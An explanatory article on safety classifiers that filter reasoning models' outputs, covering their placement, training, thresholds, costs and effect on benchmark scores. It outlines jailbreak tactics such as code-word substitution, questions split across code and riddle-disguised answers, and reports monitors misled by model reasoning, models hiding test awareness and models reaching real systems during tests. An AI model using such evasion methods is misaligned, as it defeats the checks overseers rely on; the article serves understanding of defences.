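# Output filters on reasoning models and their effect on measured performance

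## What is a filter between a model's hidden reasoning and its answer?

An output filter is an automated check that an AI developer places between a model and its user. A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a restricted category, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and a rule determines what happens if the score is too high. The system may withhold the answer, cut it off partway, or have a weaker model write a different one. Developers add filters to limit misuse, but filters also make it harder to measure what a model can do. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) usually scores whatever the system delivers, so it may count a withheld answer as wrong.

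Many of the models behind such filters are reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early one, o1, which can produce a long internal chain of thought. ChatGPT showed users a model-written summary instead of the chain itself. Programmers who used o1 through the API (the interface by which other software sends requests to a model) paid for the reasoning but could not read it. Willison called this a frustrating detail in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

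Hidden reasoning is the intermediate text that a model produces and the user sees only in part, in summary or not at all. OpenAI hid this text partly for commercial reasons, but it also wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. This required letting the model write freely, so OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to comply with its content policies, and it did not want to show users the resulting text. Hidden reasoning may therefore contain material that the developer would never deliver as an answer.

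### One request from prompt to delivery

Suppose a student asks a reasoning model why bleach labels warn against mixing it with ammonia. The model first produces its hidden reasoning, perhaps a few lines on what bleach contains and the toxic chloramine vapour the mixture gives off. Then it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The classifier runs alongside the model. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describe one design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One classifier scores the prompt, and another rescores the answer at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. In other designs, classifiers check other parts of the exchange.

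Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the developer has set the threshold, the score above which the classifier counts content as restricted, at 0.8. The student's answer names a toxic gas, so it might score 0.3 (both numbers are invented). This is well below the threshold, so the student sees the answer exactly as the model wrote it, with no sign that a classifier was running.

A score above 0.8 would have been a flag, and under Sharma and colleagues' rule the system would have blocked the output and stopped the stream at that token. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, mostly uses a fallback instead, in which the system hands the request to a weaker model. The flag and the intervention are separate steps, and either can fail without the other. In one of Anthropic's early tests, the classifier correctly flagged harmful content, but a fault in the surrounding software still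 let participants receive up to 128 more tokens.

### False positives and false negatives

A flag on the bleach answer would be a false positive, a flag on harmless content. A false negative is harmful content that scores below the threshold. Some people try to produce false negatives with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one tactic that worked in a public test in February 2025 was to replace the name of the nerve agent soman with the word "water".

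Raising a classifier's threshold blocks fewer harmless answers but lets more harmful ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier. Developers often first decide how much interruption is tolerable, then set the threshold to match. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds of several test systems so that they would refuse or flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

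Whether a flag is a mistake also depends on what the developer meant the filter to catch. The rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote for a chemical-weapons classifier listed high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals as harmless, so a flag on the bleach question would have been an error. By contrast, when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic deliberately had most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, because it wanted to release the model quickly and did not yet trust a narrower filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that a reporter triggered a downgrade that week by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?", though the same question got a normal reply shortly afterwards.

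Anthropic counts a blocked benign answer as a false positive even if the filter was doing roughly what the company had configured it to do. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of very probably benign content that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Counting these blocks as false positives makes sense for measurement, because the user loses the same answer whether the flag was accidental or deliberate.

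### A block is not a refusal

A model can also refuse by itself. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and a reasoning model may work through the relevant rules in its hidden reasoning before it refuses. OpenAI reported that this helped, with o1-preview responding safely to 93% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71% for the earlier GPT-4o. Such a refusal is the model's own output, whereas a filter is a separate mechanism that may withhold an answer even when the model did not refuse and its answer was correct.

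The sources use "refusal" both when a model declines a request and when a filter blocks it. Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both report "refusal rates" that include blocks by the classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that when a developer's API request trips a classifier, the response by default gives a reason for the "refusal", including a category. The category helps anyone running a benchmark tell whether refusals come from an overcautious model, an overcautious filter or some of each. This matters because more training might fix the model but wouldn't change the filter.

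### Why add a filter to a model that already declines?

Developers add a filter partly because trained refusals are easy to break. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no filter, which blocked 14% of them. With the classifiers in place, the system blocked over 95%. These are the developer's own figures, on attacks it wrote itself. In the public test, one entrant still found a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This happened in the last two days of a week of attempts by 339 people with some success at jailbreaking.

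The other reasons are practical. To change what a model declines by training, a developer has to alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and then check that its other behavior hasn't changed. A developer can change a filter without altering the model's weights. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, when it revised the biology classifier for Fable 5 and left the model itself unchanged. It rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

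A filter can still depend on the main model, because some classifiers use that model's internal activations and have to be fitted to it. For a public bug bounty on Opus 4.8, Anthropic had to train a separate classifier on that model's activations, and it warned that the defences were similar to Fable 5's but not identical. So although a developer can change the filter without changing the model, a new model may well need new parts for its filter.

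A developer can also lift a filter for some users and keep it for everyone else. Security professionals need to find vulnerabilities and vaccine researchers need to work with pathogens, and their requests can look just like an attacker's, so Anthropic vets the users. At the June launch, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders access with the cybersecurity filter off, and it planned a programme for biologists with the biology and chemistry filter off and the cybersecurity filter on. Doing this with trained refusals would be awkward because each combination would need its own version of the model.

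Filtering has drawbacks, mostly for users with harmless requests. Anthropic defended the broad launch filter by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. That reasoning makes sense for a programmer, but a biologist who spent those weeks using Opus 4.8 instead might disagree.

### How untouched weights can still score lower

Suppose a model can solve all 100 problems on a chemistry test, but the filter flags ten of them. The scorer receives the model's answers to the other 90 and, for each of the flagged ten, either no answer or a weaker model's answer. The published score falls unless the weaker model solves all ten, even though the original model's ability in chemistry hasn't changed.

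How much a filter lowers a model's score depends on how many tasks involve restricted subjects and on what the system does after flagging one. Fable 5 scored slightly below the unfiltered model on certain benchmarks, which Anthropic attributed to the filter. The effect is much larger when the filter flags nearly every task. The classifiers fired so consistently on tests of hacking skill that Anthropic judged Fable 5 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on them and published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.

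### From moderation tools to Fable 5

Classifiers of this family began as tools for moderating online content, such as the Perspective API and services from OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these tools made poor guardrails for chatbots. The tools ran on small models, enforced a policy that customers could not change, and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and a chatbot supplying it. As an alternative, they fine-tuned a language model on three-quarters of just under 14,000 labelled prompts and responses and kept the rest for evaluation. Meta released the model in December 2023. It takes the policy as part of its input and judges prompts and responses as separate tasks. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as the score.

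OpenAI's o1 brought hidden reasoning to a widely used product in September 2024. In early 2025, Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers, named after the "constitution" of plain-language rules used to generate their training data. An early prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks but rejected too many harmless queries. The improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

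A second generation that uses less compute followed in January 2026. A very light classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more compute. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic without letting it act, and its final decision flagged 0.05% of that traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds roughly 1% to the compute used.

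Users noticed the filters on Fable 5, whose classifiers intervened in somewhat under 5% of sessions at launch. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier per-exchange percentage, because a session is a larger unit than an exchange. Users noticed the filters mainly because they covered more topics. The January system screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's filter also covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor ("distillation"), and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic has since narrowed it. With the successor, Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users, a change that Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described as a response to a major complaint from developers.

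### One set of weights, two configurations

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, with the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has the full set of filters, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some of them lifted.

The two configurations have identical training, which makes them unusually well suited to measuring how a filter affects scores. Two models normally differ in both training and safeguards, so either could explain a gap between their scores. If both configurations attempt the same tasks with the same software and the same allowance for reasoning, any difference in their scores comes from the filter, the fallback model or ordinary variation between runs.

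The comparison is harder to make in practice. The Mythos 5 that partners use has safeguards lifted only in some areas, but Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos 5 with no safeguards, so "Mythos 5" can mean two different things. Anthropic also tended to test one configuration or the other, and only four benchmarks in the system card's summary of capability results have a score for both. Fable 5 has also changed. By August 2026 it had a new biology classifier, and its biology requests were falling back to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one that took them in June. A Fable 5 score from June and one from September may therefore come from different systems, even though the weights are the same.

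Most outside testers also have difficulty making this comparison because they can use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. They depend on Anthropic for the unfiltered results. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Testers will have the same problem with this pair, because only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1.

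## Which part of the exchange does the classifier read?

A classifier can read the prompt, the answer, both together, the hidden reasoning, the model's internal activations, or the finished conversation. This choice determines which harmful exchanges it can detect and how early it can act. It also matters for benchmarks, because a filter that reads only the opening prompt hands the task over before the main model starts it, while one that reads the answer as it is written may intervene halfway through.

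Developers can combine several of these positions. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each checking for a particular kind of harm. The positions differ in timing.

| What the classifier reads | Earliest possible flag | Delay for the user | Can it stop an answer under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Before the model starts | One check, unless the model starts writing in the meantime | No, it can only prevent one |
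| Answer as it streams | Once the answer turns harmful | Depends on how much text the system holds back | Yes |
| Prompt and answer together | On the prompt | Depends on how much text the system holds back | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning text | Before the answer starts | Usually little, because the user is waiting anyway | Yes, if the verdict comes late; otherwise it prevents one |
| Activations | On the prompt | Very little | Yes |
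| Finished conversation | After the answer | None | No |

### The prompt alone

A classifier that reads only the prompt works well when the user asks openly for something restricted, and it can stop the request before the model uses any computing power. But it has to predict how the model would answer. A question about how nerve agents affect the body might lead to first-aid advice or to something more useful to an attacker. The classifier may also flag a request that the model would have declined anyway.

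Attackers can exploit a classifier that hasn't seen the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe "reconstruction" attacks, which scatter a harmful question across an innocent-looking prompt. In their example, the prompt is code to analyse. Several short functions each return a single word, and the user asks the model to join the words into a question and answer it. No single fragment is harmful, so the prompt can get past the classifier. The question often becomes recognisable only when the model starts to reassemble it.

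On a long task, an AI agent may run commands and read the results over dozens of turns, none of which appears in the opening prompt. The developer can have the classifier check each new input, but this still leaves out whatever the model writes.

### The answer as it streams

An output classifier reads the model's reply, so splitting up the request doesn't hide the answer from it. Attackers therefore disguise the answer too. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, the user asks how to make hydrochloric acid through a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", clues that point to hydrogen and salt. The model's reply never names a chemical, so its meaning is hard to recognise without the riddle. Other attackers had the model refer to reagents as food flavourings. A classifier can recognise some disguises without seeing the prompt, such as text in base64,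 a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

These tricks also make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that split up the question and obfuscated the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a third that lowers the score less. Neither attack used a disguise that can be decoded only with the prompt, so the test doesn't show how much that kind of disguise reduces performance.

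An output classifier must also keep up with the model. Most chatbots display each piece of an answer as soon as the model produces it, so a flag stops the rest of the answer but cannot take back what the user has already read. The alternative is buffering, or holding text back until the classifier has checked it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 50 tokens a second and the system releases them in checked batches of 25. The first words appear half a second late, plus the time for the check, and the rest follow at normal speed if the classifier keeps pace. If the system held back an entire 1,000-token answer, users would wait at least 20 seconds, which many would find annoying.

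Even a system that releases text in small batches may release several before the score passes the threshold, because the first steps of a dangerous synthesis may look like ordinary chemistry. This is a reason to have the classifier predict whether the complete answer will be harmful, as the first Constitutional Classifiers did, instead of judging only the text so far.

Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, an openly available guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, classifies a chatbot's output token by token while the chatbot is still writing. Llama Guard gives one verdict on a piece of text, so a developer would have to call it repeatedly to check a stream. Both are separate from the model they guard, so a developer can use them with a chatbot whose internals are inaccessible, but they have to process all the text again.

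### Prompt and answer together

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it, which makes the riddle much easier to spot. Cunningham and colleagues' version first checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing answer in batches, reusing its earlier processing of the text instead of starting again each time.

The researchers compared this design with the older pairing of one classifier for prompts and another for answers. They paid people to attack both systems and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is roughly half the rate per query. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average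 of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find.

Context probably explains some of this improvement, but the systems also differed in other ways. The older system used a small language model to read answers, whereas the exchange classifier used a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, for everything and cost about 50% more to run. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The exact ratio is uncertain because one system had only two vulnerabilities.

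An exchange classifier can still miss harm if it reads too little of a long conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets up a comparison between a monitor that receives a single assistant message and monitors that receive the whole transcript so far. Reading the transcript helps when someone has divided a harmful project into harmless-looking subtasks. But it can lead a monitor to flag the assistant for what the user asked. For example, the monitor might flag a refusal because the request before it was alarming. One of the benchmark's prompts therefore tells the monitor to judge the assistant's latest action and not the content of the requests it received.

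### The hidden reasoning

A classifier is more likely to block a harmless answer if it also reads the model's hidden reasoning. Suppose a user asks for a nerve agent recipe and the model declines. In its reasoning, the model may identify the agent, recall which steps of the synthesis are dangerous and conclude that it shouldn't explain them. The user would receive only a two-sentence refusal, but a classifier that looks for hazardous chemistry could flag the reasoning, and the system would then block or replace the refusal. The same could happen with a safety question if the model works through the details of a hazard before giving a simple warning.

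Ignoring the reasoning has a drawback too, because the reasoning can contain evidence that the answer leaves out. If a user has told the model to write "water" for soman, the model may note in its reasoning what "water" stands for, then write an answer that looks harmless. A classifier that reads only the answer would miss that note. An exchange classifier might recover the meaning from the prompt, but only if it can work out the code itself.

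A classifier can use the reasoning without punishing the model for thinking about a hazard if it predicts whether the final response would be harmful. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) includes instructions for a classifier that makes this prediction from the chain of thought alone, and they explicitly forbid it to judge whether the reasoning itself is harmful. The nerve agent example should pass under this rule, because the reasoning is heading towards a refusal.

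This evaluation prompt comes from a research paper, and a deployed filter would face harder conditions. The model might change its approach after the classifier makes its prediction. A developer could treat the prediction as a warning and wait for the answer to confirm it, but this would mean letting the model begin its answer.

The reasoning can also mislead a classifier. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of the models' actions when it read their reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. noze attributes the difference to the monitor being persuaded by the model's own reasoning.

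The higher flag rate isn't necessarily more accurate. Many individual commands in a break-in are routine, and a filter that blocked half of an agent's actions would be little use for ordinary work. The monitor was also judging an agent's actions, which is a different task from checking an answer for dangerous information. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that giving a classifier more text always improves it.

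Reasoning text may also be getting harder to use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much deployed filters rely on a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's interest in monitoring o1's chain of thought doesn't show that it blocks answers on that basis. The phrase "reasoning monitor" is ambiguous, since it can mean a monitor that reads another model's reasoning or one that reasons before giving its own verdict. Anthropic says a classifier in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter decides whether to block "a conversation", but doesn't specify whether this includes the hidden reasoning.

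### The model's activations

A classifier can also read the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each token as it processes the conversation, and an activation probe turns them into a score. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful dialogue early, calls a monitor "same-pass" if it uses only what the model has already computed. At each token, the monitor may use the model's current internal state, a stored summary of the prompt and its own previous scores. It may not run the main model again or repeatedly call a separate guard model. The score is therefore ready before the answer is finished, with very little delay.

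A probe that scores only the tokens of the answer can still be affected by the model's hidden reasoning, because the activations at each token depend on the prompt and on any reasoning that came before. In the riddle attack, the model has to keep track of what "winter's breath" refers to in order to answer correctly, so its activations may contain this information even though the text never states it. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers appear to pick up partly different signals, and that combining them could work better than using either alone.

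Activations can also reveal things missing from the reasoning text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always write down that it recognised it was being tested, and used the model's activations to look for the unstated cases. This was research on the model's behaviour and did not involve blocking answers, but it shows why someone might not want to rely on the written reasoning alone.

A probe can also mistake reasoning about a hazard in order to decline for a harmful answer, because the activations may look a lot alike. Whether it does depends partly on what the developer trains it to predict. Cunningham and colleagues labelled each training example by whether the exchange as a whole was harmful, so a dangerous topic followed by a refusal would count as harmless. Training on these labels encourages the probe to distinguish the two cases, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so halfway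 through the text.

The other limitation of probes is that they require access to the model's internals, so a company that buys API access to another developer's model cannot use them.

### What does Fable 5's filter read?

Published accounts of Fable 5 differ on where its classifiers sit. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, they screened each prompt first, and a flagged prompt "never reached Claude Fable 5".

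Anthropic's system card describes a different arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's verdict in deciding whether to block the conversation. A model has no activations for a prompt until it starts processing it, so any prompt the probe flags has already reached Fable 5. The Batch's claim therefore can't be literally true of the cybersecurity filter.

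The description may still fit what some users experienced. If the probe fires while the model is processing the prompt, the system can hand the request to Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 writes anything. From the outside, this looks exactly like a gate. But the same article reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 partway through tasks, when it had clearly done some of the work.

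Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, give an idea of how late a flag can come. The model receives a vulnerable build of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the vulnerability. It then has up to 300 turns to build a working exploit. Anthropic tested 41 vulnerabilities, running each five times with a single uninterrupted attempt and five times with software that told the model to keep trying if it gave up early. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns.

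If the classifier had read only the opening prompt, it would have flagged each episode at the start or not at all. The average shows that many flags came later, even though the task from the beginning was to build an exploit. It doesn't show what the classifier was reading when it fired, because each command's output goes back to the model as new input, and a classifier that checked every new input could also have fired as late as turn 27. Anthropic's description of the probe is stronger evidence against a simple gate.

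These flags did not affect the published ExploitBench scores, which come from Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic presumably ran the classifiers on the same episodes without letting them intervene, since the number of episodes matches. In the released product, a flag would normally have triggered the fallback, so in flagged episodes Fable 5 would have worked for an average of about 27 turns before Opus 4.8 took over. That average could combine many flags in the first few turns with a few after a hundred or more.

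Anthropic's description covers only the cybersecurity filter, and Fable 5's classifiers for other subjects may work differently. The safest assumption for an evaluator is that the main model could stop contributing at any turn in a long task.

### The finished conversation

A classifier that reads the finished conversation has the most text to work with, which helps it detect harm that becomes clear only in hindsight. It adds no delay, but it can't stop the answer. Anthropic has long treated this kind of monitoring as a separate layer of defence. Its May 2025 report on stricter safeguards listed "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" under different headings.

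*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example, self-assessment, in which Claude checks its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it might involve, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the case, with a one-sentence explanation. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so the assessment requires only the instruction and a few extra tokens.

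Users don't see these assessments. Business Today reports that Anthropic uses self-assessment as passive monitoring, which flags conversations for investigation but doesn't block requests. It has been running since June 2026 and covers a large share of Claude's traffic. Because it doesn't change the answer, it can't lower a benchmark score the way a filter can.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%. The first two percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues do report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. However, a user may have manipulated the model during the conversation it is asked to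 assess, and Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harm when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards.

A false positive rate of 1% is much easier to accept when flagged conversations are reviewed rather than blocked. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful (an invented proportion) and that self-assessment catches 78 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. Blocking on these flags would interrupt many people needlessly, but they may still be a workable way to find cases for review, especially since the priority scores help reviewers decide which conversations to look at first.

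A classifier that reads a whole conversation can still miss an attack spread over many separate requests, each of which looks harmless. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that looks for patterns across requests, which Anthropic opened to eligible business customers in November 2026. Anthropic pointed to an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. When the system detects something similar, it sends a report to the customer's security team, which reviews the flagged transcripts and tells Anthropic what it found.

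## How is the classifier built, and what does it cost to run?

A developer building a classifier writes rules for what to allow and what to restrict, generates examples of both, trains a model on them and chooses a threshold. Running the classifier takes extra compute because it has to check every exchange, including the great majority that are harmless. Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers describe how the company built its classifiers and cut the added compute from almost 25% to about 1%.

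### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma and colleagues began with two lists of rules. For their chemical-weapons classifier, the harmful list covered acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless list was much longer. It included topics from baking chemistry to battery chemistry, and even very basic or vague information about chemical weapons.

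The researchers gave these rules to a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions without training it to decline harmful ones. The model wrote prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary Claude model would have declined to write many of the harmful examples. Even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses, and training on refusals can make the classifier worse, so the researchers used another language model to remove them from the data. They then expanded the data by paraphrasing and translating it, and added harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors.

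A developer that generates its training data doesn't have to wait for real users to ask dangerous questions. It can also change a rule and generate new examples to match, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's biology classifier. But generated conversations may not look much like real ones, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more representative of real traffic could improve their classifiers.

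### Harmless counterexamples

A classifier trained mostly on dangerous chemistry may learn to flag all chemistry. The harmless list is there to prevent this. It even includes forging money and running phishing scams, which are harmful but have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Other entries share words with the harmful list, such as purifying natural gas or developing a "release system" for a computer program, so that the classifier can't treat "purify" or "release" alone as a sign of danger.

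Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained a language model to say whether a conversation involved a cyberattack. It then began to flag chemical harm and misinformation too, even though the prompt still asked only about cyberattacks. A deployed filter with this problem would block content on subjects the developer never meant to restrict. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected the problem.

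Counterexamples also help the classifier catch harmful content. Sharma and colleagues found that including the examples generated from the harmless list improved detection of attacks by over 40% compared with leaving them out. This is probably because of the threshold. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false positives within the limit, and more harmful content then scores below it.

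More counterexamples aren't always better. Sharma and colleagues left one batch of automatically generated "benign" prompts out of their later classifiers because the prompts were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels unreliable. In early experiments, it worked better to find harmless subjects that one version of the classifier flagged too often, add them to the rules and retrain.

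### Training a classifier to score unfinished answers

Sharma and colleagues built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, using a version that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training teaches a model to treat certain things as harmful, and this can conflict with the written rules. For example, the model may treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous when the developer wants to restrict only chemical weapons.

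The prompt classifier receives a description of its task, then the conversation, then the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The probability that the model completes this sentence with a verdict of "harmful" can serve as the score. The answer classifier uses a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state into a number at every token. Completing a sentence was more accurate for both jobs, but the team accepted a somewhat less accurate answer classifier because the value head made streaming simpler and made it easy to stop an answer partway through.

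Streaming makes training harder, because each label describes a complete answer and the classifier has to score incomplete ones. Sharma and colleagues trained the answer classifier to minimise this loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse:

L = λ · L(next token) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log(pₜ) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3. The other term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which helps keep the model from overfitting to the classification task.

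The researchers also changed pₜ gradually over the first three-quarters of training, from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the filter works in use, since one score above the threshold stops the answer permanently. Using it from the beginning can make training unstable, because the model then learns from only one token at a time.

### Choosing the threshold

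As an invented example, suppose the trained classifier scores ten exchanges. The four harmful ones get 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35, and the six harmless ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 of 6 |
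| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 2 of 6 |

The classifier's recall is the share of harmful exchanges it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 raises recall from 50% to 100%, but the classifier then flags a third of the harmless exchanges. No threshold classifies all ten exchanges correctly, because one harmless exchange scored higher than two harmful ones.

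Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within certain limits. On WildChat, the system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations and flag at most 5% of single-turn queries. It could also add at most five points on OR-Bench, a test of whether a system refuses harmless prompts.

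Limiting how often a filter blocks ordinary conversations doesn't ensure that it will rarely block specialist ones. The finished system flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, it blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model itself had refused. Someone running GPQA through this filter would therefore lose about a quarter of the chemistry questions, even though the average user would hardly notice the filter. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless queries at the same level of attack detection, so part of the problem seems to be that small models aren't good enough at advanced chemistry.

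### What the 2025 system cost

How often a classifier refuses harmless requests can depend as much on the scope of its written rules as on its quality. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. A longer list of harmless content, more training data and new thresholds cut the increase in refusals to 0.38 percentage points in the improved version, but it covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

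The 23.7% increase in compute was an estimate based on prices. Sharma and colleagues compared the cost of having the two Haiku classifiers read 1,000 real exchanges with the cost of those exchanges on the main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. Input made up about 97% of the text the classifiers would have to read, so nearly all of the overhead came from checking long prompts. The estimate assumed that the classifiers read finished answers instead of checking them as they streamed, and that the system reused earlier computation where it could.

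### The exchange classifier and the cascade

Cunningham and colleagues' first change, the exchange classifier, didn't need a new training method. They used the prompt classifier unchanged because it worked well when also given the answer. Their later changes mainly aimed to reduce the extra compute this required.

A cascade uses less computing power because it runs the larger classifier only on exchanges that a smaller one has flagged. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the second-stage classifier is based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first-stage classifier is about a third of its size. The first stage has a low threshold, so it flags nearly all harmful exchanges and many harmless ones. Flagging a harmless exchange uses extra computing power but doesn't interrupt the user, because the flag only sends the exchange to the second stage.

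Suppose that the small classifier costs one unit per exchange and the large one three. Checking 100 exchanges with the small one costs 100 units. About ten of them go on to the large one, which adds 30 units. Because the small classifier checks every exchange, it accounts for 100 of the 130 units, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier. Only part of that saving came from the two-stage cascade, since switching to the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost threefold. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline saved at least as much as the cascade.

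The drawback of a cascade is that the second stage can't catch what the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those it receives (both figures are invented), the system catches 85.5%. This is why the first-stage threshold has to be so low.

### The linear probe

Since the first stage was responsible for most of the cost, the obvious next step was to make it cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear activation probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

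zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

In the first formula, ψₜ is the list of the model's activations from every layer at token t. The probe's only learned parameters are the weights w and the constant b. The function σ turns the sum zₜ, called a logit, into an estimated probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

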